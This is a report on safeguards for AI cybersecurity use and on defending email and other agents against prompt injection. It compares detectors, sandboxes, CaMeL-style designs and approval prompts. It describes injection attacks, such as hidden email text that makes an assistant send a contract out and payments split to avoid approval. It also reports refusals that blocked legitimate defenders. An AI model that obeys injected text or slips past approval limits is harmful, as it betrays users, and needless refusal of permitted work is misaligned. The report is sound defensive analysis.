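Developers outside the security profession have similar problems. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for weaknesses in a product they maintain. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer eventually used open-weight models to confirm the problem, fix it and check the result. This is one angry account, but it describes the kind of work that Anthropic says ordinary users can do without verification.

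The engineer objected to the wait for verification, the identity document and the loss of control over the company's data. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports receiving approval a few days after applying. That wait may be tolerable for planned work, but it is much less tolerable during an attack.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data to detect misuse, although organisations that already have an exemption for certain models can keep that exemption for internal work. A security team's prompts may describe unpublished flaws in its own products, which would be valuable to an attacker who stole the prompts. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which specialists accept closer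 monitoring for fewer filters.

Identity checks create another collection of sensitive data. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary but doesn't copy them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the policy in force since 8 July also covers templates of users' facial geometry, which users can't change after a leak as they could a password.

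Verification can also exclude legitimate defenders because of where they work or whom they serve. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, the risk that a government could compel access, and whether its main customers are military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies.

Cisco Talos has criticised safeguards for being too easy to get past, in its study of criminals, and for obstructing defenders, in a newsletter from the same month. In the newsletter, it also argued that each organisation should control its own safeguards. Customers who followed that advice would need more of the tools that security companies sell. The two criticisms are consistent, because a safeguard that relies on the text can let a criminal through on a false claim and still block a defender who submits a log of a real attack.

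### Why the laboratories restrict everyone

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that their safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic argues that some capabilities help attackers far more than defenders, so it blocks them even though defenders sometimes need them. Security professionals also routinely simulate attacks and develop exploits, and Anthropic says that whether this work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. It planned to block such requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to trusted users.

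OpenAI bases the argument on what its newest models can do. In expert tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the critical level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework, which requires stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before similar offensive capabilities become widely available.

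The main objection to refusals is that criminals can use unrestricted models instead. In the Talos logs, an operator did this after a commercial model refused, and the other model completed the task. Refusing therefore protects people only to the extent that the restricted model is better at the task than the alternatives. An open-weight model was good enough for the Hugging Face logs, so the refusals delayed the defenders and denied attackers very little. The case for restriction is much stronger for attacks that only the most capable models can develop. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this, since it aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't, while allowing searches for simpler ones.

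If OpenAI is right about a window, this advantage is temporary. The delay helps only if defenders can use the stronger models before attackers get something similar, so slow approvals and mistaken refusals weaken security as well as inconveniencing defenders.

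## Limiting what an AI agent can do when filters fail

Account bans and identity checks target users who want to cause harm. They do little against prompt injection, where the user is innocent and the attacker has written text that the model will read. The danger is greater when the model runs an agent, a program that lets it call tools such as a mail server, read the results and choose the next step. A user may notice a bad answer from a hijacked chatbot, but a hijacked agent can send a file or pay a bill before anyone reads its reply.

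Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send messages. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message from a stranger contains hidden text telling the assistant to send the latest contract to an outside address. A filter for dangerous content would not flag the contract. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists other things an attacker might want from such an assistant, such as deleting an urgent message or asking a colleague, in the user's name, to approve something risky.

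### Five safeguards on an email assistant

| Safeguard | Effect on the theft of the contract | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An injection detector scans each email before the model reads it | Stops it if the detector recognises the attack | Attacks worded like ordinary business mail |
| Delimiters mark each email as data | Make the model less likely to obey | The model obeys anyway |
| A permission limit removes the sending tool during summaries | Stops it | A misleading summary |
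| The user confirms every outgoing message | Stops it if the user notices the address | The user approves without reading |
| The software refuses to send to new addresses | Stops it if the attacker's address is new | A harmful message to a colleague |

The detector and the delimiters depend on how a model interprets text, and the confirmation depends on a person's attention. The other two are rules that ordinary code enforces. The sending function applies the ban by comparing the recipient with a list of addresses the user has written to before. Even if the hidden text completely misleads the model, it can't change the result of that comparison.

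A filter can miss an attack, so each time an attacker rewords the message, they get another chance to get past it. The address ban doesn't depend on the message's wording, so rewording doesn't help the attacker get around it.

But a rule covers only what its author thought of. If the assistant can also send calendar invitations, it could send the contract in one of those. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of how agents ask for authorisation, includes a test in which an agent splits a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The split payment always went through unless there was also a limit on the total, which stopped it every time. Strict rules also block legitimate work. For example, a user who may write only to known addresses can't contact a new client.

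### Injection detectors change rank with the setting

In May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda published a comparison of injection detectors on several kinds of data. They trained their own detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on three other collections. They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that uses a classifier from Protect AI. The table shows the share of attacks caught at a threshold that flags 5% of the harmless prompts in each collection.

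| Test collection | Word frequencies | DeBERTa encoder | RoBERTa encoder with written rules | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 28% | 52% | 59% | 21% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | 54% | 60% | 43% | 0.3% |
| Standard injection benchmark | 15% | 29% | 32% | 33% |

A different detector came first on each collection. LLM Guard led on the standard benchmark but caught almost no attacks in the collection whose harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks. The ranking also depends on the measure. On that second collection, the simple word-frequency detector had the highest F1 score, although DeBERTa caught slightly more attacks at the 5% threshold. DeBERTa's 60% is unreliable because it averages three training runs with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

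Real mailboxes probably contain a lot of text like the second collection, since people often write "please ignore my previous email". At the 5% threshold, a user who receives 100 harmless messages a day would have about five of them flagged.

The study is stronger evidence that detector rankings don't transfer than that any one detector is the best choice. It tested single prompts without a working agent, and the attacks in the first collection were requests for harmful content, which are misuse rather than injection.

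### Least privilege and sandboxes

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the permissions its task requires. Aalto University recommends making tools read-only where possible and checking that a tool's arguments are allowed for the current user and task. GWU says part of the reason is the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program with legitimate authority into using it. An attacker who tricked an email assistant with full access to an account could use all of that access.

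Removing the assistant's permission to send mail guarantees that injected text can't make it send any, even if the text controls the model completely. But the assistant can then only draft replies. A more flexible system grants the permission only for requests that need it, so it must have a way to decide which ones do. In Progent, a defence from 2025, a language model writes rules about which tools and arguments each task may use. Ordinary code enforces these rules reliably, but the model may get them wrong.

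A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections an agent's code can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because developers must configure each new capability. A sandbox also can't distinguish legitimate from malicious use of a permitted connection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. A sandbox could therefore keep the email assistant away from the user's other files, but it would not protect a contract already in the mailbox.

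### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply it, including these:

- **Action selector.** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results. Injected text in the results can't affect it, but the assistant can't summarise an email either.
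- **Plan then execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. An email can't add a call, though it can influence what goes into one.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model with no tools reads each email and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether it contains an invoice. A hostile email can falsify its own answer but not the others.
- **Dual LLM.** A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools.

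CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops the dual design further. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the total on the latest invoice and send it to Anna. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that searches the mail, extracts the total and sends it to Anna.
2. The quarantined model reads the invoice and extracts the total.
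3. Ordinary software stores the total as a variable and records where it came from. The privileged model can refer to the variable by name but never reads its content.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the origin of every argument against a written policy. For instance, the policy may require that the recipient's address came from the user.

Hidden text in the invoice can't make the assistant send the contract, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, explains that untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs. For example, a forged date could make an invoice look overdue and trigger a notice to a lawyer, but only if the program already includes that step.

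The guarantee also doesn't make the content true, so a forged invoice can still give Anna a false total. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that when the assistant replies to the attacker's own email, an injection could make it hide sensitive information in the text of the reply, even under a fixed plan. The quarantined model in a dual design is also still vulnerable to injection, so it should receive only the data it needs.

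Fixing an agent's plan before it reads any outside text makes some useful requests impossible. If a user writes "Do what Bob asks in his email", the assistant can't plan its actions before reading the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, and argue that an email assistant with fixed plans would be only slightly less useful. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) are much less optimistic about agents in general. They point out that outside text often contains helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying, and that agents have to revise their plans as they work.

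Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for injection attacks, require the agent to revise its plan, so a defence that keeps to its first plan does well there. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require such revision, and some involve carrying out a colleague's emailed requests. The AgentDyn tasks are deliberately difficult, so they probably overstate what a simple email assistant would lose by keeping to its first plan, but they include work that people would want to delegate.

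### What restrictive designs cost in tests

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the most extensive comparison of detectors and restrictive designs. It tested ten defences on five models, using 57 AgentDojo tasks in banking, workplace chat and travel, which were combined with attackers' goals to make 389 attack cases. In the fixed test, every attack used the same prepared wording. In the adaptive test, a second language model rewrote the hostile text over six rounds, with only a count of how often each version had worked as feedback.

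The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows how many of the AgentDyn tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive | AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| Spotlighting | 60% | 52% | 47% | 37% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 44% | 0% | 28% | 25% |
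| Protect AI's detector | 47% | 7% | 15% | 2% |
| Progent | 63% | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| ROPE | 60% | 6% | 4% | 43% |
| CaMeL | 26% | 0% | 0% | not tested |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Both detectors also removed harmless text that the agent needed, so it completed fewer tasks even without an attack. Protect AI's detector, which LLM Guard also uses, left the agent almost unable to complete the AgentDyn tasks.

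The three restrictive designs resisted the adaptive attacker much better, but CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by about 40 percentage points. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks. They note that it completed no tasks when Li and colleagues tried it there. Progent reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo but almost to zero on AgentDyn, where the agent has more tools and accurate permissions are harder to assign.

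ROPE had the best balance. It blocks a tool call when a sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient, came from untrusted content rather than the user. Ma and several of the same colleagues designed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

How much the user leaves open also affects the risk. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, 31% when the agent had to find a detail, such as an amount, in outside text, and 54% when the text determined the action itself. For an email assistant, the three kinds of request might be "Send Anna this note", "Send Anna the total on the invoice" and "Do what Anna asks in her email". In the third case, an attack can look like an ordinary request, because the user has asked the assistant to follow instructions from an email. Only 24 cases were of this third kind, but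 most other detectors showed the same pattern.

The case for a restrictive design is weaker if the model resists injection. Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence completed 70% of the AgentDojo tasks, and adaptive attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time. CaMeL lowered attack success to 0.5% but also reduced task completion to 40%. Few people would accept that loss in an assistant that summarises newsletters, though a bank might accept it in one that moves money. The 1.8% is a lower limit, because the attacker had only six rounds and no information about the defence.

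Newer models can be more resistant still. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against agents for programming and web browsing. None of the 720 attempts on each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 succeeded with auto mode, in which probes scan outside text and a classifier reviews each action. But only 0.09% succeeded without these safeguards, so the test could barely measure what auto mode added. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.8% of the time with automatic review and 19% with full access. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to any of the models tested.

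### Why people approve without reading

A confirmation step could make an agent safer without blocking any action the user wants, but only if the user examines each request. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic got clearer evidence from a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each programming session, it replaced one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the decline within sessions suggests that repetition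 itself reduces attention.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so at least for commands of this kind, human review would have added almost nothing as a second layer, raising the total blocked by about half a percentage point.

Habit only partly explains why people keep approving an agent's requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Many prompts also give people too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script, which shows the script's name but not what the code will do.

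A prompt asking the user to approve an email can have the same defect. "Send this message to Anna?" looks harmless if the user can't see that the payment details in the message came from a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new problem for agents, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

Asking users for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action and blocked 60% of the excessive ones. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as sending information.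 They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the excessive actions.

The rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Yan tested an assistant that exceeded its task without an attacker, so the percentages may not apply to prompt injection. Yan also assigned some people to the rules group after random assignment ended.

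A developer can make confirmations more useful by reserving them for actions that a rule can't settle. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports that an agent completed all 97 AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task, although simulated users gave the approvals. The email assistant could send routine messages without asking and request confirmation only for a new address, showing the full message and where the address came from. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating messages within an organisation as safe, because an attacker may want to deceive a colleague rather than steal data.

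Another option is to ask the user to approve the whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may have nothing to do with safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans more carefully. With a design like CaMeL, the user could approve "find the invoice total and send it to Anna" before any model has read a stranger's email. The user would still have to check the total, since a forged invoice can change the amount without changing the plan.
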